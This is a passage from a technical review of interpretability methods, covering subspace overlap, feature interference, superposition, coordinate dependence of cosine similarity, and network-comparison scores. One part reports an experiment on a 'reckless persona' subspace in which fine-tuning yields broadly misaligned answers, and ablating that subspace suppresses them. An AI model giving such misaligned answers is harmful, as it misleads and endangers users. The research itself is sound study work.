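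Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and repeated the procedure with contrasts in writing style and topic:

| Contrast | Mean overlap between subjects |
|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 |
| Writing style | 0.801 |
| Topic | 0.455 |
| Random subspaces | 0.00078 |

The persona score is about 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120, and all six pairs of subjects scored between 0.479 and 0.545. Style scored higher, but Nadaf points out that the difference between formal and casual writing looks much the same in medicine and in code, so a high score for style is unsurprising. That score doesn't show that the reckless persona is a kind of style.

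To test that possibility, Nadaf combined the four subjects' subspaces into one eight-dimensional core for each contrast. The persona core had an overlap of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core. Both are far above the chance level of 0.0016 but well below 1, so the persona core is largely distinct from the other two. This conclusion applies to the descriptions Nadaf used, and other descriptions of style might produce a core closer to the persona's.

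### The effect of k

The choice of k can change a result completely. Suppose two concepts in a high-dimensional space each vary mainly in a plane. In one case, the planes are orthogonal but the concepts share all their weaker directions. In the other, the concepts share a plane but each one's weaker directions are orthogonal to the other's.

| k | Separate planes, shared weaker directions | Shared plane, separate weaker directions |
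|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

At k = 4, the overlap can't distinguish these opposite cases. Four principal angles of 45 degrees would also give 0.5. This matters for the persona score of 0.513, because the leading direction in each subject accounted for 43–50% of the total squared length and the other three may have accounted for much less. Nadaf fixed k at four before the experiment, so it wasn't chosen to suit the result, but that doesn't show that four is the right number.

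The individual principal angles show how the similarity is distributed. Of the eight cosines between the persona and style cores, only the first one or two were substantial, so the similarity is concentrated in a few directions. Engels and colleagues' version of superposition requires every vector in one feature's subspace to be nearly orthogonal to every vector in another's. Even the smallest principal angle must therefore be close to 90 degrees, which a low average overlap does not guarantee.

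### Eigenvectors that turn easily

Subspaces also change with the sample of inputs, and they change most when the cut-off k falls between eigenvalues that are close together.

Take a covariance matrix with 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading eigenvector is (1, 0). Now suppose that sampling error adds 0.02 to both off-diagonal entries, which is a typical error for 2,500 independent inputs if the coordinates are normally distributed. The leading eigenvector turns by an angle θ, where

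tan 2θ = 2 × 0.02 / (1.01 − 0.99) = 2,

so θ is about 32 degrees. With k = 1, the overlap between the old and new subspaces is only 0.72, although the concept hasn't changed. If the eigenvalues were 2 and 1, the same addition would turn the eigenvector by about 1 degree and leave the overlap above 0.999.

The plane that contains both eigenvectors stays the same in either case. Seven days evenly spaced on a circle have equal variance in every direction of their plane, so a one-dimensional subspace for weekdays would be arbitrary. A two-dimensional subspace can be stable if the third eigenvalue is much smaller than the first two.

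Resampling the inputs and recomputing the subspace shows whether it is unstable in this way. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) did this for subspaces of language-model behaviours and found them stable.

### Chance levels that are too low

The chance level k/m applies when a concept's subspace could point anywhere in the activation space, but real activations vary mostly in a small part of that space. If their variance were spread evenly over 20 of 5,120 dimensions, two random four-dimensional subspaces within those 20 would have an average overlap of 0.2, which is 256 times k/m, even if the concepts were unrelated.

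Before training, the subspaces of the five processes in Shai and colleagues' transformer overlapped substantially at every k, although random planes in its 120 dimensions would have an average overlap of only 0.017. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a stricter baseline than random subspaces.

In Nadaf's comparison, the persona overlap score (0.513) is hundreds of times the chance level (0.00078) but only about 1.1 times the score for a topic contrast. The difference between the two scores is unlikely to be accidental (p = 0.0017 in a test that shuffled the persona and topic labels). But since a topic contrast produces nearly as much overlap, most of the persona score's excess over chance needs no explanation specific to personas.

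A better baseline draws random subspaces from the covariance of the data. Elsayed and colleagues used this baseline and found that the preparation and movement subspaces were closer to orthogonal than it predicted. The formula k/m could not have shown this. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured the raw overlap of eigenvectors between families of language models and found that only about 9% of it remained after comparison with a matched baseline. These eigenvectors described the models' output probabilities, not their activations.

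A random baseline matched to the covariance of the activations can also fail. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a single coordinate held 59% of the variance in a Qwen model and 32% in a Llama model. Random directions drawn from such a covariance nearly all point along that coordinate, so they lie almost entirely within any subspace that contains it. The baseline overlap is then close to 1 and can hide real similarity. The paper proposes dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, leaving out tokens with massive activations, and recomputing both the subspaces and the baseline.

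The same problem affects experiments that remove a subspace. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. But a random subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space usually contains little of the activations' variance, so removing it disturbs the model less. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal share of the activations.

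## When overlap becomes interference

Cosines and subspace overlap measure how closely the directions of features align. The effect of that overlap depends on how the network uses the features, including how often they are active on the same input. The angle between two features doesn't determine this frequency, which can be zero for features with similar directions and high for nearly orthogonal ones.

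### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that includes both geometry and use. For directions of length one and feature values that are never negative, the effective interference between features i and j is

(w_i·w_j) × (average of f_i f_j over all inputs).

The average of f_i f_j is the co-activation frequency, meaning the share of inputs on which both features are non-zero, times the mean product of their values on those inputs. Effective interference is therefore a product of three numbers:

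| | Cosine | Co-activation frequency | Mean product | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.0002 |
| Pair B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.001 |

Pair B has five times the effective interference of pair A, although its cosine is one-tenth as large. But when both features are active, pair A's interaction averages 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 0.05 for pair B. Pair A is therefore the greater concern for someone worried about rare, large errors, so the three factors are worth reporting along with their product.

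The measure comes from the average squared length of h, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy. Expanding the average of |f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + …|² gives each feature's own contribution, the average of f_i², plus the effective interference of every ordered pair. Interference is called constructive when it is positive and adds energy, and destructive when it is negative and removes energy.

Costa and Tolooshams warn that the sign of the interference doesn't imply that it is helpful or harmful. A reconstruction's error also depends on how well the reconstruction lines up with the original activation, which the sign doesn't determine.

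### When only one feature is active

Features that are never active together have zero effective interference, but an active feature can still disturb the readout of an inactive one.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls this alternating interference, and uses "simultaneous interference" for inputs on which both features are active. If two on/off features have a cosine of 0.3, reading along w_1 gives 0 when neither is on, 0.3 when only feature 2 is on, 1 when only feature 1 is on, and 1.3 when both are. A threshold between 0.3 and 1 removes the alternating interference. Simultaneous interference is harder to remove, because the output should be the same at 1 and 1.3 but much lower at 0.3, and a ReLU keeps rising above its threshold.

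If two features are each on independently with probability p, exactly one is on with probability 2p(1 − p), which allows alternating interference, and both are on with probability p², which allows simultaneous interference. At p = 0.01, these probabilities are 1.98% and 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, so as features become sparser, simultaneous interference shrinks relative to the benefit, while alternating interference does not. Since toy models use more superposition when features are sparser, Gurnee and colleagues infer that the harm from simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features share dimensions.

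So the claim that overlap matters only when features are active together assumes a decoder that can filter out the other cases.

### Overlap and interference in sparse autoencoders

Costa and Tolooshams measured effective interference in sparse autoencoders trained on 768-dimensional activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and used about 40 of them per token, so the average pair was active together on only about six tokens in a million.

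During training, the total squared overlap between directions rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. This happened in all four families of autoencoder tested, which differ in how they limit the number of active features.

A tied autoencoder, the simplest version, shows why. It uses the same direction to read a feature's value and to write it back. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the activation is w_1 + w_2. Reading along either direction gives 1.5, so the reconstruction is 50% too long. Training can reduce this error by turning the directions towards a right angle. The error arises when both features are active, so training mainly separates pairs that are often active together and leaves other pairs free to overlap. Costa and Tolooshams proved this only for two active features and one small training step, but the trained autoencoders showed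 the same tendency.

An untied autoencoder has separate directions for reading and writing, so it can read two features accurately even if their writing directions overlap. In these autoencoders, the positive and negative interference terms together made up about 40–50% of the reconstruction energy. Some of these terms cancelled, leaving a net contribution of about 15–25%. Cancellation was stronger in the tied versions, where interactions could be large even when the net value was small.

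The untied autoencoders had more interference but also better reconstruction, leaving 8.3–8.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.0–12.6% for the tied ones. They also had more weights to adjust, so the comparison can't show that interference caused the improvement.

These percentages describe the autoencoders' features and may not describe Pythia's own. If an autoencoder splits a feature with value 2 into two identical copies with value 1 each, the reconstruction stays the same, but half of its energy now counts as constructive interference. The dictionary also varies between training runs. When Costa and Tolooshams retrained with different random seeds, the average cosine between a direction and its best match in another run was between 0.43 and 0.71, depending on the family.

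### Why correlated features can help each other

In the simplest case of helpful overlap, two features share one dimension and have the same value f. If both directions are 1/√2, then h = √2 f, and reading h along either direction gives exactly f, with half contributed by each feature. But if feature 1 occurs alone with value 1, both readouts are 1/2, so the decoder underestimates feature 1 and falsely detects feature 2.

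Prieto and colleagues generalise this to many features, measured as deviations from their averages. For an autoencoder without a ReLU, the best Gram matrix projects the feature values onto the m leading eigenvectors of their covariance. If the feature values vary in at most m dimensions, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference on feature i must equal

(1 − |w_i|²) f_i.

The other features supply exactly what the feature's own contribution lacks. Real data only approximately fit into m dimensions, so some errors remain. A ReLU with a negative bias can then suppress false positives, and a network can combine the two mechanisms.

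Sharing also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the directions add up to m in the projection solution, but to d if the network gives every feature a direction of length one and filters out the interference. Weight decay, a training penalty on large squared weights, therefore favours the projection solution, which relies on correlations.

Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders with a ReLU on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle that followed the cycle. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were orthogonal. The data were the same each time, so the correlations alone did not determine the geometry.

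### The bag-of-words experiments

Prieto and colleagues then used real text, where the correlations between features are more complicated. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring order and repetition. An autoencoder of the kind that Elhage and colleagues used had to compress each input and rebuild it. Each word is a feature, so the features are known exactly.

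With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports, proper names and verbs, formed clusters. At 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker without weight decay and reappeared with it. They were visible with three methods of plotting the directions in two dimensions, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the leading principal components of the month data form a circle even without a network. The months met the definition of linear superposition because none of their directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

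The word "Christmas" shows how the two mechanisms combine. When it was the only word in the input, its reconstructed value was 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raised this value in real passages. But the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas". If a passage contains related words but not "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative constant keep the output low.

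The reconstruction of "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network barely reconstructed the word in isolation, but on real passages the word's R² was above 0.5. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word.

As the network grew, the representation of frequent words depended less on overlap with neighbouring words. The months became nearly orthogonal at a width where the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. In a network with 800 dimensions and a lenient R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition.

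A word can have a sensible position on the map even if the network represents it inaccurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters. The network had learned which words they tend to appear with, but it didn't reliably represent whether a given low-R² word was present.

These experiments show that correlations can produce clusters and circles, but the task makes this outcome likely, since the network is trained only to reproduce lists of words that occur together. Prieto and colleagues found the same shapes in a small transformer, but they trained it on a similar task, listing the words that had appeared so far.

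### Incidental and structural sharing

Ivanov and colleagues contrast incidental sharing, which saves space by combining unrelated features that rarely occur together, with structural sharing, which reflects a relation in the data.

Incidental sharing depends on how often features occur together, while structural sharing depends on whether they are related. These categories aren't opposites, and co-activation doesn't reliably separate them, because related features can occur together often or rarely depending on what counts as an input. For example, Monday and Tuesday are related, but a single word can't be both. If each input is one word, the two features are never active together and have no effective interference. If each input is 20 paragraphs, they may often be active together.

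Sharing can also serve no purpose. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which several features ended up on the same neuron even though the layer had room for all of them. The random starting weights placed them together, and regularisation or noise during training kept them there.

Making the layer wider can help distinguish some of these cases. Overlap that exists to save space, whether between related or unrelated features, should shrink in a wider layer, as the months' overlap did, while a circle that a calculation requires should remain.

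### Does superposition explain where features are?

Some interpretability researchers argue that the superposition hypothesis does not explain feature geometry. They imagine having a perfect list of a layer's features, with a clear description of each and its value on every input. If superposition fully explained the layer, the directions would matter only because they must be nearly orthogonal, and the researchers could rebuild an equivalent layer from the list by assigning nearly orthogonal directions at random. But the rebuilt layer would not arrange the weekdays in a circle or cluster related topics, and later layers might depend on those arrangements. Adding the matrix of directions to the list would restore the geometry without explaining it.

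One reply is that the correlations between features determine everything. This is trivially true if "correlations" means the inner products of the feature directions, since these fix the directions up to a rotation or reflection. The substantive claim is that correlations in the data predict those inner products. The bag-of-words experiments support this claim for one kind of network. They are also evidence against a strong version of superposition in which only the total overlap matters, not which features overlap. The original toy models didn't support that version either, since Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features change the geometry.

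Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to word embeddings and large language models in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word embeddings.

The four seasons show the idea in miniature. Suppose a table of co-occurrence scores has 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

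| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The eigenvector for 1.9 has the same value for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two eigenvectors for 0.9 are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order.

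The months' geometry persisted even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once. Time of year is a natural candidate, since words like "snow" and "harvest" could still indicate where each month belongs. The directions of two features can therefore reflect a relation even if the features are never active together.

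Other symmetries produce other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chords in Bach's chorales and to the names of objects in the night sky. Word co-occurrence placed the objects on a sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 to their true positions, where 1 is a perfect match.

Data correlations can't explain every arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities tended to occur together. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the subspace with the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that subspace reduced it to 22%. Prieto and colleagues call such coordinates value-coding features, because the network represents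 a quantity it needs for the task. The map follows from these coordinates and doesn't require superposition.

The origin of a shape also doesn't show whether or how the network uses it. The weekday circle may come from word statistics, but Engels and colleagues showed that moving an activation around it changes a model's answers. The argument about geometry is therefore right that a list of features is incomplete, but for months and topic clusters, much of what is missing can be predicted from the data.

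### What the eigenvalues can distinguish

The frame operator F can't detect interference, because it contains no information about when features are active. Suppose two features have directions of length one with a cosine of 0.5, and each is on (1) for 10% of inputs:

| Active together | Effective interference | Eigenvalues of F | Eigenvalues of the covariance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.12 and 0.05 |
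| Independently (1% of inputs) | 0.005 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.135 and 0.045 |
| Always | 0.05 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.27 and 0 |

The covariance does change, but interpreting the change requires knowing the feature directions, since overlap and correlation can produce the same covariance.

If the mean isn't subtracted, the eigenvalues add up to the energy, which is 0.2, 0.21 and 0.3 in the three cases. Each feature contributes 0.1 on its own, and if these contributions are known, subtracting them from the total gives the net interference. The total doesn't distinguish constructive from destructive terms, so it wouldn't show the cancellation in the tied autoencoders.

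A pair of equal eigenvalues, like the two values of 0.9 for the seasons, is consistent with a circle, but orthogonal features with equal variance also have equal eigenvalues. Swapping the labels "summer" and "autumn" in the table would put the seasons in the wrong order without changing the eigenvalues, so checking the order requires the eigenvectors and the labels. A correctly ordered circle could still come from word statistics or from a calculation that uses angles. Telling these apart requires co-activation data and, ideally, an experiment that changes the data or the task.

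## How the choice of coordinates changes the answer

Every cosine and eigenvalue so far depends on the ordinary inner product. But a researcher can often rewrite a network's activations in other coordinates without changing its outputs, and this can change all the cosines and eigenvalues.

### One function, many geometries

Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix V. Choose any invertible m-by-m matrix M, then replace h with Mh and V with VM⁻¹. Since

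(VM⁻¹)(Mh) = Vh,

the network computes the same function as before. Its feature directions, however, change from w_i to Mw_i. The Gram matrix becomes WᵀMᵀMW, the frame operator becomes MFMᵀ, and the covariance becomes MCMᵀ.

For example, take two uncorrelated features with variance 1 and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let M have rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). M maps these directions to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the overlapping pair from earlier sections. If the next layer originally read f_1 and f_2 directly, its new weights have rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the exact readouts given earlier for this pair.

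| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the features | 0 | 0.6 |
| Eigenvalues of F and C | 1 and 1 | 1.6 and 0.4 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.47 |
| Dimensionality of each feature | 1 | 0.74 |

Rotations and reflections leave all four rows unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts common measures by which coordinate changes leave them unchanged. Rotation and uniform scaling do not change cosines, principal angles or participation ratios. Any invertible change preserves rank and whether one subspace contains another.

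Whitening, the most drastic case, uses M = C^(−1/2), which turns the covariance into the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue is then 1, so the participation ratio is m whatever it was before.

Changing coordinates with M = F^(−1/2) turns any set of directions that spans the space into a tight frame. All the features become localised, and their total dimensionality reaches m. Each feature's dimensionality then equals its leverage, which no invertible change of coordinates affects. The saturation that Ivanov and colleagues measured therefore depends on the coordinates. This isn't a problem in their toy model, because the network reads features with the same matrix that writes them, which fixes the inner product, but other networks may not do this.

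### The case against angles, and the limits of whitening

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates and is not intrinsic to what a network has learned. In physics, "gauge freedom" is the freedom to change a description without any observable effect.

Cain inserted invertible matrices into two small trained image classifiers and undid them in the final layer, so the predictions stayed the same. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the cosine between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average, and each input kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. The effect grew with the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest stretch. At a ratio of 20, about 37% of inputs in the second network had a new nearest neighbour.

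Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. In the digits network, whitening set all the eigenvalues, which had ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, to 1. This stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest, which also magnifies any sampling error in the weak directions.

Whitening can also create overlap. The covariance section described two pairs of features with identical covariance matrices, one orthogonal with correlation 0.5 and the other uncorrelated but 60 degrees apart. The same whitening matrix makes the second pair orthogonal but gives the first pair a cosine of −0.5. Whitening removes the correlation between coordinates, whether that correlation came from overlap or from features that occur together.

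Researchers can also choose an inner product for a specific purpose. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product, which is meant to make the directions of concepts orthogonal when those concepts can vary independently. It whitens with the covariance of a language model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. But Golechha and colleagues, cited in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that whitening and high dimension can produce near-orthogonality by themselves. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that the model has separated the concepts.

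### What real networks leave free

Cain acknowledges that larger networks may allow fewer changes of coordinates. In a transformer, the layers read from and write to a shared activation vector called the residual stream, so any change of coordinates has to work for all of them. Normalisation layers add a further restriction. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Stretching the residual stream more in some directions than in others changes its length by a factor that depends on the input, and no fixed change to the weights can undo that.

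*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the RMSNorm gains stay in place and distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the function are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average coordinate, allows reordering but not independent sign flips. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its output scores by about 106, whereas permitted changes in seven other models altered theirs by less than 0.0002.

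Moving the gains into neighbouring weights allows any rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this to LayerNorm by rewriting it as centring followed by RMSNorm. None of these changes affects angles or eigenvalues in the residual stream, so Cain's objection is much weaker there.

The choice of coordinates has a stronger effect inside attention heads. A head's attention weights depend on the inner products of query vectors with key vectors. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose preserves these products but can change the angles between keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could therefore discard the keys of different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

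| Location | Changes that preserve the function | Angles and eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm gains in place | Reordering and sign flips | Unchanged |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm gains in place | Reordering, or flipping all signs together | Unchanged |
| Residual stream, gains moved into other weights | Any rotation or reflection | Unchanged |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible change, or fewer if the head encodes positions by rotation | Can change |
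| Neurons with a ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling of each neuron | Can change |

The last row follows from ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for positive c, so the next layer can undo each neuron's rescaling.

Training can favour some of these equivalent versions over others. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that with weight decay on both the encoder and the decoder, the optimal versions differ only by rotations and reflections. If the encoder and decoder have one weight each, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same reconstruction because their products are equal. Their squares add up to 2 and 100.01, so weight decay strongly favours (1, 1). The proof covers only linear autoencoders, and a penalty on the product alone would not distinguish the two pairs.

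The type of penalty also matters for learned embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some linear models the cosine similarities are arbitrary, while in others the penalty implicitly controls them. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that scaling the vectors to length one during training, rather than afterwards, removes the freedom to rescale coordinates.

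Rescaling coordinates can change the angles between vectors without changing their lengths. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 leaves the four vectors (±1/√2, ±1/√2) at length 1, but changes the right angles between neighboring vectors to 60 and 120 degrees.

The choice of optimiser can also make training depend on the coordinate axes. Adam, a common optimiser, does this because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that started as the same function but differed by a rotation of their query and key weights. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. Under plain gradient descent they stayed equivalent. So Adam does single out coordinates, but what the network learns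 depends partly on an arbitrary rotation at the start.

A researcher may reply that they are studying the trained weights, so it doesn't matter that other weights would compute the same function. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this but asks for evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone generalises from it. Such stability is possible. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that networks that generalise well can have different representations, but that robustness to noise in the weights forces the representation to reflect the task. They analysed two-layer linear networks and ran simulations in non-linear ones.

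### Why networks with the same features can look different

Two standard methods compare networks using pairs of inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the mean activations, tabulates the inner products between the inputs' activations in each network, and takes the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long vector.

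In their work on comparing networks, Liu and colleagues show that both scores reduce to a comparison of Gram matrices. Let G_a and G_b be the Gram matrices of two networks that represent the same features. As in the covariance section, the inner product of the activations for two inputs is fᵀG_a g in one network and fᵀG_b g in the other. The scores depend on the average product of these two numbers,

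average of (fᵀG_a g)(gᵀG_b f).

If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ggᵀ is the identity, which leaves the average of fᵀG_aG_b f. Averaging over f gives trace(G_aG_b), the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing by the same quantity for each network with itself gives

score ≈ trace(G_aG_b) / √(trace(G_a²) trace(G_b²)).

This is the cosine between the two Gram matrices. The feature values no longer appear in it, so it measures only how similarly the two networks arrange their features. The score is 1 if the networks differ only by a rotation. The two versions of the 2-by-2 example compute the same function, but their score is 2/√(2 × 2.72), or about 0.86.

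Superposition can lower the score much further. The formula accounts for the score of about 0.045 given earlier for two networks that store the same 16,384 features along independent random directions in 768 dimensions. If the directions have length one, the diagonal entries contribute 16,384 to trace(G_aG_b), and the products of off-diagonal entries average zero. The diagonal entries also contribute 16,384 to trace(G_a²), but the off-diagonal entries are squared there, so they add 16,384 × 16,383/768, or about 349,500. The expected score is therefore about 16,384/365,900.

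A measure that ignores all invertible changes of coordinates, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), doesn't solve this problem. CCA finds the linear combinations of each network's activations that correlate most strongly. But the two networks keep different 768-dimensional summaries of the features, and no linear map turns one into the other, so the mean squared correlation would be only about 768/16,384, or 0.047. With fewer inputs than dimensions, however, CCA generally gives any two networks a perfect score.

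The 0.045 figure is an extreme case because it assumes that all features have equal variance. With unequal variances, the same calculation gives about m/(m + P − 1), where P is the participation ratio of the feature variances. If P were 768 instead of 16,384, the expected score would be about 0.5.

In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) found a related effect when they randomly projected activations to fewer neurons. The leading eigenvectors were preserved if the eigenvalues fell quickly, while the others mixed, which lowered the CKA score.

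### When less similar networks score higher

A low score would matter less if it still ranked pairs of networks correctly, but superposition can reverse the ranking. Suppose that each network has d features along random directions, and that the two networks share a fraction u of them. Only the shared features contribute to the numerator, so

score ≈ u √(D_a D_b),

where D_a and D_b are the average feature dimensionalities, each about m/(m + d − 1) for its network's width m.

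If two networks have the same 1,000 features but widths of 690 and 230, their expected score is √(0.41 × 0.19), or about 0.28. If two networks with 1,000 features each share only 80% of them but both have a width of 690, their expected score is 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.33. The second pair shares fewer features but scores higher because it compresses its features less.

Liu and colleagues produced this rank inversion in the simulations mentioned earlier. They fixed one network's width, varied the other's up to the same width, and let the networks share 70% to 100% of their features. Similarity could therefore rise with model size because larger models compress their features less, even if the features themselves are no more alike.

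### Comparing recovered features

If sparse features are recoverable, researchers can compare the recovered values instead of the activations. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 1,024 known features and recover them. A linear regression from one network's recovered features to the other's activations fit almost perfectly until the layer became too narrow for recovery. The same regression from the raw activations fit worse as compression increased.

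Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations alone restored much of the lost similarity, though less than training with the true features did. The autoencoders had the correct number of features and the correct number active per input, but nobody knows these two numbers for a real network.

Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from the pretrained image encoders DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, autoencoder features from one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. This is consistent with superposition, but the test favours the autoencoders. Liu and colleagues trained them jointly on each pair, so each encoder had already learned to help reconstruct the other layer. The autoencoder also supplied twice as many predictors as the raw activations.

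Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, avoided the first problem by training a separate autoencoder for each network. They compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One of their scores, soft matching, pairs individual neurons by correlation. It rose in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but fell in an intermediate one.

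Soft-matching scores can't isolate superposition, however, because they also fall when orthogonal features are rotated relative to the neurons. Linear regression isn't affected by rotation, so it gives better evidence. Autoencoder features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than raw neurons did. They also improved predictions of human brain responses to images, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. But predicting one autoencoder's features from another's was mostly less accurate than predicting neurons from neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest this is because reconstruction errors in both autoencoders add up, and they acknowledge that autoencoders might construct new features instead of recovering existing ones.

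Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared 30 representations from text, image and multimodal models. They measured how closely two models agreed on an input's ten nearest neighbours. Agreement was usually higher for autoencoder features than for the original activations, especially between text and images. Subtracting the mean and rescaling the original activations also raised agreement for every pair, so part of the mismatch between models comes from a shared offset rather than from how they arrange features. Bangachev and colleagues used nearest neighbours because autoencoder features are never negative, which can bias scores such as CKA.

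## From overlap scores to claims about features and behaviour

Overlap scores describe geometry, but researchers often use them to support broader claims, such as that a network represents a particular feature or that changing one behaviour will disturb another. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim by the evidence that each one needs. For the feature "this text is in French", they are:

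1. **Representation:** some decoder that uses the activations predicts whether a text is in French better than a guess that ignores them.
2. **Accessibility:** a decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy.
3. **Identification:** a method recovers the feature's direction from the activations, apart from its sign, its length and its place in the list of features.
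4. **Functional substitution:** the network behaves the same when a reconstruction of its activations replaces the originals.
5. **Causal use:** changing the feature changes the network's behaviour by the proposed route.
6. **Mechanistic explanation:** an account based on features correctly predicts the results of new interventions, both inside the network and in its output.

The levels are not strictly ordered. A decoder may recover a feature's value even when several sets of directions fit the activations equally well. A substitute may preserve the network's output but compute it differently.

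### Where the spectral measures fit

| Measure or test | What it requires | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dimensionality, frame operator | Feature directions | None by itself, because it assumes identification |
| Participation ratio, effective rank | Activations | None about a particular feature |
| Values along principal components | Activations and labels | Representation, or accessibility if the accuracy is high enough |
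| Overlap between concept subspaces | Activations for inputs chosen to vary each concept | None by itself, because it only compares where the activations vary |
| Replacing activations with their leading principal components | A run of the network on the result | Functional substitution |
| Removing or changing a subspace | A run of the network on the result | Causal use, given suitable controls |

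In the last two rows, eigenvectors specify which change to make, but the evidence comes from how the network responds. None of these tests provides a mechanistic explanation, which also has to describe what later layers compute from the features.

### Why principal components are not features in general

Researchers have used principal components to study neural networks for decades. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used them to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word.

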